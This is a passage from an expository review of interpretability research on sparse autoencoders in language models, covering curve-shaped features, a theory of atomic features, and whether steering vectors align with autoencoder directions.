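Nobody knows α or β for real models, so Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. More encouragingly, they found that the loss stopped improving after a few directions when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. If the weekday feature in GPT-2 is a cone, it varies in the same way.

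Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many dictionary directions it took to rebuild the curves for concepts such as years, weekdays, temperatures and colours. Ideally, a small fixed group of directions would span each curve. On artificial data, autoencoders came close to this when the number of active directions was about right. On Llama, adding directions kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions that each curve occupied. The directions covered overlapping pieces of the curve, and some were largely redundant. Among the directions for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active once every decade, while others carried information about the decade.

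Bhalla and colleagues analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, so a sparse sum of directions describes these activations fairly well. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because enough short straight pieces can approximate any curve. In the extreme case that Smith mentions, an autoencoder could learn one direction for every data point. The result casts doubt on the idea that each dictionary direction corresponds to one of the model's own variables, since a direction that responds to a few neighbouring years may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

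It also complicates the search for more curves. Bhalla and colleagues grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had, but failed to recover the right groups for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping directions by how often they were active together worked better, and a related method found a curve that seemed to encode uncertainty in scientific measurements.

### A theory of atomic features

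Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that the directions are basic. In their theory, a model has a fixed set of M atomic features, each with its own direction, and every activation is a sum of at most K of these features in non-negative amounts. The directions must also be different enough that a decoder, possibly a non-linear one, can recover the amounts.

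They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions in total would need at least 2K directions for some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent a single word for the pair. But describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "no pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

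Nobody can check the theory against a list of the true features, so Peng and colleagues derive predictions about sparse autoencoders. As a dictionary grows, it should recover more and more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. They tested three consequences on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

- Directions in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in each of five larger ones, up to a size of 131,072.
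- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share directions. Pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59%, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
- Large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features, such as "music", "jazz" and "John Coltrane". On three sets of labelled examples, recovery at every level was best in the two largest sizes.

These results count against the common view that sparse autoencoders learn unstable features that only get narrower as the dictionary grows. They test the theory itself less strictly. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size m recovers on the order of m^(1−1/a) features. With a = 2 and m = 4,096, that is about 64, up to a constant factor. The experiment found nearly 3,000 persistent directions, but far fewer would also have been compatible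 with the theorem. A defender of the theory could also attribute missing features to a dictionary that is too small or has the wrong number of active directions.

Stable directions could also have other causes. If texts fall into recurring clusters, such as tennis reports or recipes, separate dictionaries might find the same clusters even if there are no atomic features. Principal components are a weak comparison here because they depend heavily on the data. The evidence also covers only how embedding models store information, and none of the three tests by Peng and colleagues involves interventions. They name residual streams as a natural next test.

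They argue that curves are consistent with the theory, because separate directions can produce a curve if neighbouring features tend to be active together. For example, suppose each weekday has its own perpendicular direction, and "Monday" activates Monday's direction by 1 and Sunday's and Tuesday's by 0.5, with the same pattern for every other day. The cosine similarity between two activations is then 0.67 for neighbouring days, 0.17 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. The seven points form a ring, and its plane accounts for 81% of their variance.

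A ring in a plot therefore can't show whether the ring or the seven directions are basic. Swapping activations within the plane wouldn't settle it either, because the plane would carry most of the difference between days in both cases. But the two views imply different results when we train several autoencoders. If the curve is basic, many sets of directions cover it equally well, so different training runs should produce different sets. Bhalla and colleagues use this to explain why learned dictionaries vary. If the directions are basic, every run should produce the same ones. Peng and colleagues measured persistence across whole dictionaries, and a useful next step would be to measure it for the directions that cover one curve. Colour would be a better choice than weekdays, because weekday activations cluster around seven points, which could lead every run to the same directions on either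 view.

### Do steering vectors contain the matching features?

If concepts are directions and sparse autoencoders find them, a vector that steers a model towards a concept should contain the autoencoder's direction for that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this at five layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using 950 concepts and four ways of making steering vectors. The matching direction was among a vector's top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Some methods produced vectors that aligned with autoencoder directions, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet were nearly perpendicular to the directions for their concepts.

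Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but a failure could also mean that the autoencoder hasn't found the right direction. Results from *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark that supplied some of Shukla's concepts, give good reason to suspect the autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, difference-in-means directions were among the best methods for detecting concepts, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either detection or steering. So a useful direction for a concept can exist even when the autoencoder's dictionary has no good match for it. Given results like these, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) recommends autoencoders for finding unknown concepts and simpler methods for concepts we can already name.

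The mismatch could also arise if both the concept and the dictionary are linear. Dictionary directions can only add to an activation, whereas a steering vector may work partly by removing something from it. If the autoencoder also splits a concept into many narrow directions, as Bhalla and colleagues found for curves, none of them has to stand out in the steering vector.

The forum post *Symbol concept dissociation in SAE steering* describes a case where the decomposition worked better, using a direction that controls how neurotic a model's behaviour is. Of the 32 dictionary directions most aligned with it, 11 were among those related to the concept, and none were among those that best tracked the number stating the level of neuroticism. Vectors rebuilt from only the 8, 32 or 128 largest components still steered the model, and the effect was strongest with 32. We can't infer from a single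 trait how often steering vectors decompose this well. Rebuilding Shukla's 950 vectors in the same way would show whether their largest components produce the steering effect, even if their labels don't match the concept.
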